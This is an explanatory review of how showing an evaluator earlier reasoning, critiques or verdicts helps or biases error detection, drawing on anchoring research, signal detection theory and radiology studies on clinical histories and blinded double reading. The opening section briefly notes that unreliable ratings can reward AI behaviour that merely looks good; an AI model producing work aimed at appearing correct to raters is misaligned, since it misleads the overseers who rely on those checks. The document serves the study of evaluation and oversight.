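# How giving an evaluator earlier reasoning helps or biases its search for errors

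## What an evaluator can be told in advance, and how the effect is measured

Anyone who sets up a check on an AI system's work has to decide whether to show the checker the system's reasoning first, later, or not at all. Suppose a system has calculated how much tax a small company owes and written two pages of reasoning, and an accountant must approve the figure before the company files it. If the accountant reads the reasoning first, they may find a mistake that they couldn't have found from the figure alone. But they may also find each step plausible and accept a wrong figure that they would have caught by doing the calculation themselves.

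An evaluator is a person or a model that examines a piece of work and reports whether it contains errors. A language model in that role is called a model judge. AI developers depend on both human evaluators and model judges. They train models partly on human ratings, so a rater who overlooks an error may reward it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that unreliable feedback can favour behaviour that merely looks good. Model judges score outputs for training, filter content and decide whether a draft needs another revision (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*). An error that the evaluator misses reaches the user or affects how the next model is trained.

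### What the evaluator can receive

Prior reasoning is any account of the case, from someone else or from an earlier round, that the evaluator receives before giving a verdict. Such material differs mainly in how much of the conclusion it contains. Background facts, such as a company's change of legal form in March, contain none of it. Evidence, such as invoices or the relevant paragraph of the tax code, bears on the answer but does not settle it. A rationale argues for an answer and usually comes from whoever produced it. For a language model, the rationale is often a reasoning chain, the step-by-step text that the model writes before its final answer. A critique points out supposed errors, such as the use of a wrong depreciation rate in step four. A verdict is a conclusion without the grounds for it, such as a score of 4 out of 5 or the word "correct".

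An evaluator usually receives several of these kinds of information together. A critique nearly always implies a verdict, and a rationale for a tax figure contains the figure. Experimenters can separate them, as Jain and colleagues do when they vary search results, evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence. Separating them is useful because an evaluator can use each kind differently. The accountant can look up an invoice, redo a step, or check an objection against the tax code. Given only a verdict, the accountant has nothing to check and can only decide how much weight to give it, if any.

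The evaluator may get the material at the start, or only after writing down a first judgement. A blind reading is an evaluation by someone who has not seen an earlier reader's conclusion.

### Why the same material can help and hurt

The most obvious benefit of earlier reasoning is that it directs the evaluator's search. An accountant with an hour to check two pages of calculation can use a critique of step four to decide where to start. Earlier reasoning can also supply facts the evaluator lacks. An accountant who doesn't know that the company changed its legal form in March can approve the wrong tax rate even after reading every line carefully.

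Prior reasoning can also correct the evaluator's expectation of how likely an error is. An accountant who learns that the system gets one return in three wrong has reason to look harder than one who believes it almost never fails. It is less certain that people use such information. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which some subjects were told that a group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. When asked about a member they knew nothing about, the first subjects correctly put the chance that he was an engineer at 0.7, and the others at 0.3. After reading a short description of a man, written to be useless for telling engineers from lawyers, both sets of subjects answered 0.5. If evaluators behave the same way, they could disregard a warning that a third of the answers are wrong once they read a particular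 answer in detail.

The harms come from much the same properties. Anchoring is the pull of a judgement towards a value or conclusion seen earlier, and the classic demonstration is in the same article. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. Subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the starting number was 10, and 45 when it was 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

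An anchor can also come from the person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there. An evaluator who returns to a case may be similarly anchored by their own half-formed view from an earlier round.

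FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a record of replications, lists a 2024 study by Röseler and colleagues that found that anchoring was robust and that advance warning did not change its strength. Replication Index, a site that scrutinises psychological research, concludes that incidental anchors, numbers that merely happen to be nearby, have very small effects or none. This limit offers little reassurance about a reviewer who sees a colleague's score, because that score is about the very thing the reviewer has to judge.

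Unlike the wheel's random number, a competent colleague's score deserves some weight, and Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy. Movement towards an earlier judgement therefore doesn't prove bias. To test for bias, an experimenter has to plant a score that is wrong, or unrelated to quality, and see whether evaluators follow it anyway.

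Search narrowing is a fall in the catch rate for errors that the prior reasoning does not mention. For example, the accountant who goes straight to step four may never reach step nine. In a close parallel from visual search, *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis on people who overlook things in plain view, found that searchers with cues missed more of the uncued targets than searchers without cues. When the researcher repeated the experiment in virtual reality, informative cues had much the same effect, while results with uninformative cues were closer to those with no cue. Informative cues therefore narrowed the search more consistently, which suggests that supplying only good pointers may not avoid the problem.

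An evaluator who finds no fault in a rationale may also feel that the check is done, even though this shows only that the argument is coherent. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people trust a prediction more when its inputs agree, yet inputs that agree because they are redundant add little, and a prediction from independent inputs can be more accurate. A model's answer and its rationale are redundant in this way. If the model misread the invoice, the misreading is probably in both, so their agreement gives the accountant almost no information about the invoice.

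### Catch rates, false alarms and discrimination

Two proportions describe how well an evaluator separates faulty work from sound work. The catch rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real errors that the evaluator reports. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the evaluator reports as faulty. Each rate can mislead on its own. For example, an evaluator that reports every item as faulty has a catch rate of 100%, and a test set of only faulty answers could not distinguish it from a perfect evaluator.

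Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, offers a way to combine the two. The theory treats each item as giving the evaluator some impression of wrongness. Faulty items give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so some sound items seem worse than some faulty ones. The evaluator reports an error whenever the impression passes a certain level, the criterion. Two separate things then determine the results: how far apart the impressions from faulty and sound items lie, and where the evaluator has put the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

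d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination is measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages for faulty and sound items, which is 0 when the evaluator cannot tell the two apart. The distance of the criterion from the neutral point midway between those averages is c, which is negative when the evaluator is readier to report an error and positive when it is more reluctant.

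Accuracy doesn't separate sensitivity (d′) from response bias (c). The cognitive science encyclopedia OECS compares two people in a memory test, one with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16, the other with 0.98 and 0.50. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, but both have a d′ of 2.0, so their memories are equally good. The second is less accurate because they say yes more often, with a c of −1 compared with 0 for the first.

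The same thing can happen when an evaluator sees earlier reasoning. Each row of invented figures below describes an evaluator judging 100 faulty answers and 100 sound ones.

| What the evaluator has besides the answers | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ | c | Judged rightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| A harsh critique of every answer | 84 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% |
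| A verdict of "correct" on every answer | 50 | 16 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 67% |
| Good evidence on every answer | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |

The harsh critiques raise the catch rate from 69% to 84% without making the evaluator better at telling faulty work from sound work, so reporting the catch rate alone would be misleading. A general instruction to be suspicious might have had the same effect. Good evidence produces the same catch rate with about a third as many false alarms, which means the evaluator has become better at telling the two apart.

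The harsh critiques look less worthwhile when errors are rare. If 50 answers in 1,000 are faulty, they would catch seven or eight more errors but add about 180 false alarms. That could still be worthwhile if an error in a tax return is ruinous and a second look takes a minute. A change in the criterion is not automatically a bias, since an evaluator who has just learned that errors are common should change it. It is measured separately from the ability to detect errors because the two need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in their readiness to report faults, and a remedy aimed at that would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing the faults.

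The measure d′ is independent of the criterion only if the impressions from faulty and from sound items both follow normal curves with the same spread. Researchers can check this with graded ratings but not with simple yes-or-no answers. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 also makes z infinite, so researchers with small samples have to adjust such rates first. These measures fit best where each item gets one yes or no. A reviewer of a long report may find two real errors and report five false ones, and then a count of false alarms per report may be more useful than d′.

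### A break-even rule

The catch rate can hide a gain on some errors and a loss on others. The algebra below, illustrated with made-up numbers, shows when the gain outweighs the loss. The subscripted letters are catch rates, unrelated to the criterion c.

Let an unaided evaluator catch a share c₀ of errors. With prior reasoning in hand, the evaluator catches a share c₁ of the errors that the reasoning points at and a share c₂ of those it leaves out. If the reasoning points at a share q of all errors, the new catch rate is

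q c₁ + (1 − q) c₂.

This exceeds c₀ only when q(c₁ − c₂) is greater than c₀ − c₂. Provided that c₁ is larger than c₂, the prior reasoning therefore helps when

q > (c₀ − c₂) / (c₁ − c₂).

Suppose the accountant alone catches half of all errors. With a critique, the accountant catches 90% of the errors it mentions but only 40% of the rest, because it draws attention away from them. The critique then helps only if it covers more than 20% of the errors (0.1 / 0.5). If it covers 60%, the accountant catches 70% of all errors (0.54 + 0.16). If it covers only 10%, the accountant catches 45% (0.09 + 0.36), which is worse than with no critique, even though every error the critique mentions is real.

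The break-even point depends heavily on how much the critique narrows the accountant's search. If the critique does not distract the accountant, c₂ equals c₀ and any true pointer is a gain. If c₂ drops to 0.2, the break-even point rises from 20% to about 43%.

The rule also assumes that the errors in the critique are no easier to catch than the others. This may be its least realistic assumption, because critics, human or otherwise, may well find the obvious mistakes first. Suppose the accountant would have caught 85% of the errors in the critique without it, and half of the rest. The critique then raises the chance of catching each error it includes by only 5 percentage points and still lowers the chance of catching each of the others by 10, so it has to cover more than two thirds of all errors before it helps.

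The false alarm rate has to be calculated the same way. Suppose the accountant alone reports errors in 20% of sound returns, and the critic objects to 30% of sound returns. With the critiques, the accountant reports errors in 50% of the sound returns the critic objected to and 10% of the others. The overall false alarm rate is then 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22. With the critique that covers 60% of errors, d′ would rise from 0.84 to about 1.30, and with the one that covers 10% it would fall to about 0.65.

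Research on alarms suggests that real aids can also fall below a break-even point. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone and watch its gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. Two more groups had alarms that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to missing failures. Under heavy workload, pilots without an alarm caught 92% of failures and pilots with the perfect alarm caught all of them. Pilots with the alarm prone to false alarms caught 42%, and those with the alarm prone to misses caught 58%. The groups were small and each pilot met only ten failures, so the percentages are rough, but the gap to the unaided group is wide. Wickens and colleagues cite a threshold of about 70% reliability below which such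 aids stop being useful. That figure concerns how often an alarm is right, which is a different quantity from q, so it doesn't confirm the 20% above or any other value.

The pilots' eye movements help to explain the result. Pilots with a perfect alarm spent 5.7% of their looking time on the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots without an alarm, because they took silence to mean that all was well. Under heavy workload, pilots whose alarm was prone to false alerts took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. A critique can cause both problems. The evaluator may assume that whatever the critique omits is sound, or it may ignore a good objection after seeing many bad ones.

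### Why results must be split by whether the reasoning was right

Over-reliance means doing worse than unaided when the supplied reasoning is wrong, and under-reliance means failing to gain from it when it is right. People can over-rely on machines, but they also ignore good advice from them. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a highly sensitive automated aid (d′ of 3) gave participants a judgement on each trial and an estimate of its certainty. Participants performed close to what the least efficient models of combining the aid's judgement with their own would predict, and pairs of human collaborators made much better use of each other's judgements.

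Overall accuracy can hide the effect of giving an evaluator a rationale. Suppose an evaluator working alone judges 70% of answers correctly. It then judges 100 answers, each with a rationale and a verdict, and 80 of the verdicts are right. Its accuracy rises to 80% on those 80 answers but falls to 30% on the other 20. The total is 64 + 6 = 70 correct judgements, the same rate as before, so a study that reported only the total would show no effect.

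The total would also be a poor guide to any other setting. If the same evaluator were given harder questions, where the supplied verdict was right only 60% of the time, its accuracy would fall to 60%. On easy questions, with the verdict right 95% of the time, it would be about 78%. These differences would come only from the mix of right and wrong reasoning, not from any change in the evaluator. A study in which the supplied reasoning is almost always correct can therefore provide little evidence about over-reliance, because it contains hardly any cases in which over-reliance could occur.

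If the supplied verdicts are right 80% of the time, an evaluator who copied them every time would score 80% and beat the one who tried to think. The copier would be worthless as a check on those verdicts, though, because it would miss every error in them. Someone who wants the best single answer might reasonably accept that, but it is unacceptable when the evaluator's job is to find errors. The relevant measure for that job is accuracy on the cases where the supplied reasoning is wrong.

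Researchers commonly sort cases by whether the final verdict was right, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this can misclassify the reasoning behind the verdict. A reasoning chain may end in the wrong tax figure and still quote the right invoice. The accountant could then do better with the chain than without it, even though the researcher has classed the case as "wrong".

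## Radiologists reading with and without the patient's history

Radiologists have long argued about whether they should know a patient's history before they interpret the images, and have tested this in more than 20 experiments. A clinical history can include the patient's symptoms, past illnesses and medication, the referring doctor's suspected diagnosis, and the question the doctor wants answered. This information ranges from background facts to something close to a verdict. Radiologists look for abnormalities in a body rather than mistakes in someone's work, so catch rates and false alarms in this section refer to abnormalities.

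### The same films, read twice

In the usual experiment, radiologists read a set of films knowing little more than each patient's age and sex. Weeks or months later, they read the same films again with the history. Because the readers and films are the same, differences in the readers' skill or the films' difficulty cannot explain a change in the results. The researchers also need an independent standard for judging which readings are correct, such as the patient's later course or the agreement of a panel of experts.

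Rickett, Finlay and Jagger (1992), in *The importance of clinical details when reporting accident and emergency radiographs*, had five radiologists and two emergency doctors each read 50 sets of X-rays, 30 with subtle fractures and 20 without. For half of the sets, the readers received the history and the exact location of the symptoms. Six months later they read all 50 again with the information swapped, so neither condition always came first. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) report in their systematic review, *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, that correct readings rose from 72% to 80% with the detailed information.

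Other researchers did not swap the order of the readings. Song, Song and colleagues, in *Impact of clinical history on film interpretation*, had radiologists and trainees interpret 109 patients' films first without the history and then with it. Tudor used the same order in 1997 with five radiologists, who waited five months between readings. Their accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, according to a summary in *Radiology reporting*. When the history always comes second, practice or memory could produce part of the gain. Memory is probably the smaller concern. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, found no evidence that recall of earlier readings affects results. In the one study they found that tested this, seven of eight radiologists remembered none of the mammograms they had already interpreted in their own clinic, and the group did no better on those than on unfamiliar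 ones.

In many of these experiments, readers give graded ratings instead of a yes or no. Researchers can then draw an ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every possible criterion. The area under the curve is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal film more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Like d′, the area does not rise just because a reader becomes more willing to report abnormalities. For Song's readers, it rose from 0.75 to 0.84.

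### What the reviews found

Three systematic reviews reach broadly favourable conclusions, but they draw on many of the same experiments, so they are not independent confirmations. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, included only experiments in which the same readers interpreted the same tests with and without clinical information, under otherwise identical conditions. Across the 16 qualifying articles, clinical information improved accuracy overall and never significantly reduced it. The gain was smaller in the ten articles that used patients' actual histories than in the six that used constructed ones. The smaller gain is probably the better guide to ordinary practice, because a researcher can write a history that points clearly to what is on the film, whereas a hurried doctor's note may be vague or wrong.

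Yapp and colleagues reexamined the question in 2022 using 22 studies. According to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, performance with a history improved in 15 studies, did not change significantly in six and declined in one. In two studies, readers with a history were better at marking the right spot on the image but no better overall.

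Castillo and colleagues included 20 studies and also concluded that clinical information improves radiologists' reports. The quality of the evidence was moderate, with a median score of 4 out of 9 on a standard checklist, and only one study had a control group. Some details of the review are also unreliable. Its text lists Babcook, Norman and Coblentz's *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (1993) among the studies with a significant improvement, but its table shows more false positives and a slight decline in performance for that study. The text also gives 38% as the share of reports that changed in Leslie, Jones and Goddard's *The influence of clinical information on the reporting of CT by radiologists* (2000). In that study, two radiologists reported on each of 50 patients, and 19 of the 100 reports changed, or 19%. The 38% seems to come from dividing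 19 by the number of patients.

A tally of favourable studies also gives little information about how the history helps or what happens when it is wrong. The individual experiments are more informative on both.

### Better discrimination or more reports

Doubilet and Herman published perhaps the most striking result in 1981. According to Castillo and colleagues, the study used seven chest X-ray cases containing eight subtle abnormalities. Readers found the abnormalities 38% of the time when given an unrelated history and 84% of the time when the history suggested the abnormality. They also raised nine false alarms, all of which the history had suggested.

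Nine false alarms on seven cases are too few to show how much of that jump is better discrimination. If the false alarm rate had stayed the same, d′ would have risen by 1.3, a very large improvement, but if the rate had risen from 5% to about 36%, d′ would not have changed. Doubilet and Herman concluded only that a suggestive history seems to lower specificity, the share of sound cases that readers correctly pass. The comparison readings came with an unrelated history rather than none. That history may have drawn readers away from the abnormality, so the 38% catch rate may be lower than the same readers would have managed with no history.

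Sarwar and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2014, which Castillo and colleagues also tabulate. Seven readers looked for subtle fractures in 226 foot X-rays, once with a written history and once with a drawing that marked where the foot hurt. With the drawing, the catch rate rose from 67% to 73% and the false alarm rate fell from 7% to 6%. Calculated from these rates, d′ rose from about 1.92 to 2.17, while the criterion c barely moved, from 0.52 to 0.47. The fall in false alarms could easily be chance (p = 0.33), but d′ would have risen to about 2.09 even without it. The drawing therefore seems to have helped readers distinguish feet with fractures from feet without them, though the gain was far smaller than Doubilet and Herman's headline figure. Readers were also about 6% faster with the drawing.

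Even a higher d′ or ROC area can overstate the benefit, because a history is evidence about the diagnosis. People with broken wrists usually have painful wrists, so someone who read only the histories could get an ROC area above 0.5. Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy*, argue that a simple comparison of readings with and without prior information can therefore make the information look helpful when it is harmful.

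Irwig and colleagues had radiologists read ultrasound scans of women with breast symptoms, with or without an earlier mammogram on view. With the mammogram, the ROC area for ultrasound was 4.6% higher. They then combined the mammogram and ultrasound results in both conditions, as a doctor with both reports might do, and the difference became much smaller. Most of the apparent gain came from information that the doctor could have added afterwards.

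An invented example shows why this matters to the doctor who receives the report. Suppose that 10% of patients who have a wrist X-ray have a fracture, odds of 1 to 9. One patient's fall and swelling triple the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%, and a faint line on the film triples them again to 1 to 1, or 50%. A radiologist who knows the history therefore reports a 50% chance of fracture. If the referring doctor assumes this figure is based on the film alone and adjusts it for the history, the history is counted twice. The odds triple again to 3 to 1, and the doctor believes a fracture is 75% likely, even though the radiologist read the film correctly.

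### History before or after the film

Only one study in Castillo and colleagues' review, by Berbaum and colleagues in 1994, tested the timing of the history. Nine readers looked at 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children under three conditions. The ROC area was 0.745 when readers had the history before viewing the film, 0.693 when they received it afterward, and 0.675 when they had only the child's age and sex. The advantage of early over late history was statistically significant, but the difference between late history and none was not.

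This design partly addresses the worry that the history is itself evidence. About three quarters of the gain disappeared when readers got the history late, even though they knew just as much when they gave their verdict as readers who got it early. Timing should not have mattered if the history only helped readers weigh what they had already seen, so this suggests that the history mainly affected how they looked at the film.

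Chilcote's editorial *Clinical history and visual assessment of diagnostic tests in radiology* (1990) offers an explanation. Studies from the 1950s onwards had found that many of the lesions that experienced radiologists miss are obvious in retrospect, so the fault lay with the reader and not the image. Recordings of eye movements showed that readers left parts of a film unexamined and kept going back to abnormalities they had already found. Chilcote argues that the brain receives only fragments of an image and gives them meaning by matching them to patterns in memory, and that a reader who has the history knows which pattern to try. He compares this to the drawing that most people see as a vase until someone tells them to look for two faces.

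Another possibility is that readers who got the history late had become attached to their first judgement and adjusted it too little, much as Tversky and Kahneman's students did with their half-finished multiplication. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A second full search with the history in hand might recover most of the benefit if early history improves the first look, but it might help much less if the problem is attachment to a first judgement.

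A late history can still be useful. The consultants in Leslie and colleagues' study interpreted CT scans, which show the body in cross-section, before and after they learned the clinical information. The researchers could follow up the patients for 15 of the reports that changed, and ten of those reports had become more accurate. Some of the improvements might have come from a second look alone. But reporting a CT scan involves explaining findings as well as noticing them, and a late history can help with the explanation. Berbaum and colleagues' result concerns noticing abnormalities on plain films, so the claim that history must come first is safest when limited to that task.

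Some radiologists prefer to read the film before the history, so that the history cannot bias them. By doing so, they give up most of the history's help with detection, according to the 1994 figures.

### Wrong histories

If a history can change what a reader perceives, it can also make the reader perceive things that are not there. Babcook and colleagues asked radiologists to look for signs of bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, on children's chest X-rays. They had sorted the films beforehand into definite bronchiolitis, equivocal bronchiolitis, equivocal normal and definite normal. Each film came with a history of either "bronchiolitis" or "well child". The history was true for all the definite films and half of the equivocal ones, and false for the other equivocal films.

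When a normal film came with a history of bronchiolitis, readers reported more signs of the disease and were more confident about them. But the history did not significantly change the number of signs they reported on equivocal films of children who did have bronchiolitis. Babcook and colleagues concluded that the history altered how readers interpreted the features themselves, beyond adding confirming information. An evaluator with this bias would find it hard to correct, since the signs would seem to be on the film.

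The CT study found harm from wrong histories too. Five of the 15 followed-up reports became less accurate after the radiologist learned the history, which was incorrect in three of those cases and apparently correct in the other two. (Castillo and colleagues' table reverses the numbers, as though five histories had been wrong and three of them had done harm.) These numbers do not show how often wrong histories cause harm, since other wrong histories may have left the report unchanged.

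Boone and colleagues describe an experiment outside radiology, which Bytzer ran at a medical conference in 2007. The 129 participants, who did not know they were in a study, diagnosed five endoscopy cases presented with deliberately misleading background information. Two of the cases were identical, but only 23% of participants gave them the same diagnosis. It seems unlikely that three quarters would have been inconsistent without any background information, though some no doubt would have been.

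The main evidence on the other side is Berbaum, Franken and colleagues' *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs* (1986). Six readers examined 43 chest X-ray cases with and without a suggested diagnosis. Correct suggestions improved detection. Plausible but wrong ones led to very few false alarms, and readers still reported the real abnormalities as accurately as they did without any suggestion. This is evidence against search narrowing, because a wrong suggestion did not make readers more likely to miss the abnormality it left out. However, this is the one study that Castillo and colleagues excluded for poor quality. They gave it 2 points out of 9 and judged its outcome measurements unreliable.

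The two sets of results may be compatible. Babcook and colleagues found that radiologists reported false signs on films that were hard to read, where there was something faint to misinterpret. On a clearer film, a radiologist may check a wrong suggestion and drop it. If so, a wrong history is most dangerous on hard films, where a radiologist would most like help.

Patient histories are often wrong or incomplete. Lacson and colleagues (2018), whose study is also in Castillo and colleagues' review, compared the requests for 315 scans with the notes in the patients' records. In 43% of cases, the request was incomplete or at odds with the notes in a way that could have affected the interpretation. Many of these requests probably left out something useful rather than stating something false, which would deprive the radiologist of helpful information but not create a false expectation.

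### Direct questions

A referring doctor can also ask the radiologist a specific question. Aubin and colleagues (2010), whose study is in the same review, gave six radiologists 79 MRI scans of the neck. In about half the scans, a vertebral artery, one of the two that run up through the neck bones towards the brain, took an unusual course. Surgeons need to know this because they can injure such an artery during an operation. When the request listed only the patient's symptoms, the radiologists did not describe the arteries in any report. When the request included a question about the arteries and a definition of the anomaly, they described the arteries in every report. Three of the six classified all the scans correctly, and the other three missed one anomaly each.

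The catch rate thus went from zero to about 99% without any false alarms. Unlike the suggestive histories, the question did not hint at the answer, since it would have been equally appropriate for a normal neck. The radiologists may have noticed some of the anomalies even when they reported none, and left them out because nobody had asked about the arteries and a standard report does not cover them. The experiment therefore measured what readers report more than what they can perceive. Either way, a report that did not mention the arteries gave no assurance that they were normal.

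Cohen and Ellett (2012) found a similar effect with X-rays that doctors had ordered for children with feeding tubes. Radiologists reported the position of the tube's tip in 134 of 141 cases when the doctor had asked for it, but in only 4 of 13 when the doctor had not. Whether the question made radiologists overlook other abnormalities remains unknown, because neither study was designed to measure this.

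### Expecting disease to be common or rare

A reader's view of how common the disease is in the whole set of films could shift the criterion in the same way as one patient's history can. Boone and colleagues found only three experiments that varied the actual proportion of abnormal cases. In one of them, from 1996, Egglin had six radiologists look for blood clots in images of the lung arteries. They caught 60% of the clots when 20% of the cases were abnormal, and 75% when 60% of the cases were abnormal. The radiologists did not know the proportions and could only have picked them up from the cases. The set contained just 24 cases, so the difference may be partly due to which ones happened to be in it.

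Gur and colleagues reported no comparable effect in 2003 or 2007. Their 14 readers interpreted chest images in sets where between 2% and 28% of cases were abnormal, and accuracy did not change significantly. Readers were more confident that a specific abnormality was present when abnormalities were rare, which is the opposite of what a simple shift in expectations would produce. These results do not necessarily conflict with Egglin's, because 28% is well below Egglin's 60%. Many radiology experiments also use proportions well above 28%, because researchers add abnormal cases to get enough data from a manageable number of films. Such experiments may therefore overstate how many abnormalities radiologists catch in screening, where nearly everyone is healthy.

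Radiologists' beliefs about how common disease is may matter more than how common it actually is. In an experiment discussed by Castillo and colleagues, Littlefair and colleagues manipulated how much disease radiologists expected to find. Those who expected more were more likely to call a normal image abnormal. Castillo and colleagues caution that the conditions were extreme and not typical of clinical work. Even so, radiologists still seem to respond to their expectations when they have an image in front of them, whereas people in the engineers-and-lawyers experiment disregarded the proportions once they had a description. A warning that errors are common could therefore make an evaluator report more of them, whether or not the evaluator gets better at telling errors from correct work.

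### Which histories help most

A history is most likely to help with detection if it is true, specific, and available before the reader starts to search. Some experiments may have found no benefit because their histories were not specific enough. The clearest gains come from studies that told readers where to look, such as the two on fractures by Rickett and Sarwar. In a 1988 study by Berbaum and colleagues, seven readers of 40 X-rays of injured limbs were significantly more accurate when the history gave the location of the injury. Doshi and colleagues (2017) asked patients with abdominal pain to fill in a questionnaire about their symptoms, their past surgery and where it hurt. When two radiologists reread 100 CT scans with the answers, one found the cause of the pain in seven more cases and the other in four more.

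The largest null result is for general histories. Cooperstein and colleagues (1990) had five radiologists read 247 chest X-rays with and without a history, and checked their readings against the judgement of a group of 20 radiologists. The history made no significant difference to the detection of lung nodules, collapsed lungs or interstitial disease, which affects the tissue between the air sacs, but it added about 6.5 seconds per case. Good, Cooperstein and colleagues published a second paper on the subject in the same year. The teams overlap and the two papers may rest on the same readings, so it is safer to count them as a single null result.

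One explanation is that a radiologist checks every chest film for nodules and collapsed lungs anyway, so a general history adds no new place to look. If Cooperstein's readers also had to rate each film for each of the three conditions, the rating form would have prompted them to look for all three in both readings. In another 1988 experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, which fits this explanation, a tentative diagnosis helped readers find varied and complex lesions on chest films but not simple nodules.

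In 1996, von Kummer and colleagues had six readers look at brain scans, then look again half an hour later knowing which side of the patient's body was weak. They found no significant difference between the two readings. But the readers had known from the start that the patients were having strokes, so they may already have had the most useful part of the history.

A history also helps less when the image is clear. Mullins and colleagues (2002) compared scans whose requests mentioned a possible stroke with scans whose requests did not. On CT, where early strokes are hard to see, radiologists caught 52% of strokes when the request mentioned stroke and 38% when it didn't. On MRI they caught about 95% either way. The two groups were different patients, and doctors may mention stroke when the signs are more obvious, so the CT figures probably overstate how much the mention helped.

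Less skilled readers appear to depend on the history more. Chilcote describes a comparison of orthopaedic surgeons and radiologists of similar experience looking for fractures. Both groups did better with a history, but the surgeons relied on it much more heavily and could not match the radiologists without it. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* reports a similar pattern for cancer scans. A trainee gained more from clinical information than two experienced radiologists did, although a single trainee is weak evidence. A less skilled reader has more to gain from an accurate history, but is presumably also less able to notice when the history is wrong. Neither comparison gave both groups false histories to test this.

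## Radiologists who see a colleague's or an AI's earlier reading

A colleague's report states a diagnosis, which a patient's history usually doesn't. Radiologists often see such reports because patients return for further scans and trainees write drafts for consultants to approve. In a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology, Smith introduced the term "alliterative error" for the repetition of an earlier reader's mistake. If the first reader misses an abnormality or overstates the importance of a harmless finding, the next reader may do the same after seeing the first report. The next reader can be the same person returning to the case later.

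Radiologists often name alliterative error, in which an earlier reading leads a later reader into the same mistake, as a cause of mistakes. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues found few studies of it in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021). They looked for it in the records of English breast screening, where two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast).

### Double reading and arbitration

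In double reading, two readers each decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. When they disagree, English centres send the case to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decides. The screening software shows the second reader the first reader's decision unless a reader turns on a blind setting, which replaces the decision with the word "Entered".

Cooper and colleagues analysed the records of 1,119,191 women who attended 43 centres between 2012 and 2014. The second reader was blinded to the first reading for 34% of them. Among women attending for the first time, an unblinded second reader had a 74.7% chance of recalling a woman whom the first reader had recalled, compared with 69.8% for a blinded one. If the first reader had passed the woman as clear, the chance was 2.3% in both conditions. Seeing the first reading thus seemed to influence second readers only when it was a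 recall. One possible reason is that first readers pass about 95% of women, so a pass gives the second reader almost no information. A recall is unusual and may prompt the second reader to look for whatever the colleague saw.

It may be reasonable for a second reader to give some weight to a competent colleague's suspicion, but doing so can prevent arbitration, which weighs the two readers' opinions against each other and normally begins only when they disagree. Some centres also reviewed recalls that both readers wanted, but elsewhere these women were recalled without arbitration. Second readers who couldn't see the first reader's decision disagreed with 38.6% of the first readers' recalls, compared with 33.0% for those who could. If seeing the decision caused that whole difference, about 56 of every 1,000 women whom first readers wanted to recall missed an arbitration that might have spared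 them further tests.

### What blinding did to recalls and cancers

After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women with a blinded second reader and 4.16% with an unblinded one. The odds of recall were about 8% lower with blinding for a 60-year-old at her first screening (odds ratio 0.923, 95% credible interval 0.864 to 0.986) and about 13% lower for a woman of the same age who had attended before (odds ratio 0.871). The odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 1.029 (0.970 to 1.089), so the data fit anything from a slight loss to a modest gain with blinding. The share of recalled women who had cancer was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without.

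Blinding was associated with about two fewer needless recalls per 1,000 women. When Cooper and colleagues also counted cancers found within three years of a clear screening, the catch rate was 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without, and the false alarm rate was 3.1% with blinding and 3.3% without. These rates give a d′ of about 2.80 with blinding and 2.77 without, so the programme as a whole was barely better with blinding at telling women with cancer from women without it.

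Even this small difference may not come from the blinding. Centres and readers chose whether to use it, and those that did may have had more experienced staff or screened a different population. The first readers' decisions offer a check, because first readers decide before there is a second decision to copy. They also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%). That gap is more than half as large as the one among second readers (4.73% compared with 5.18%).

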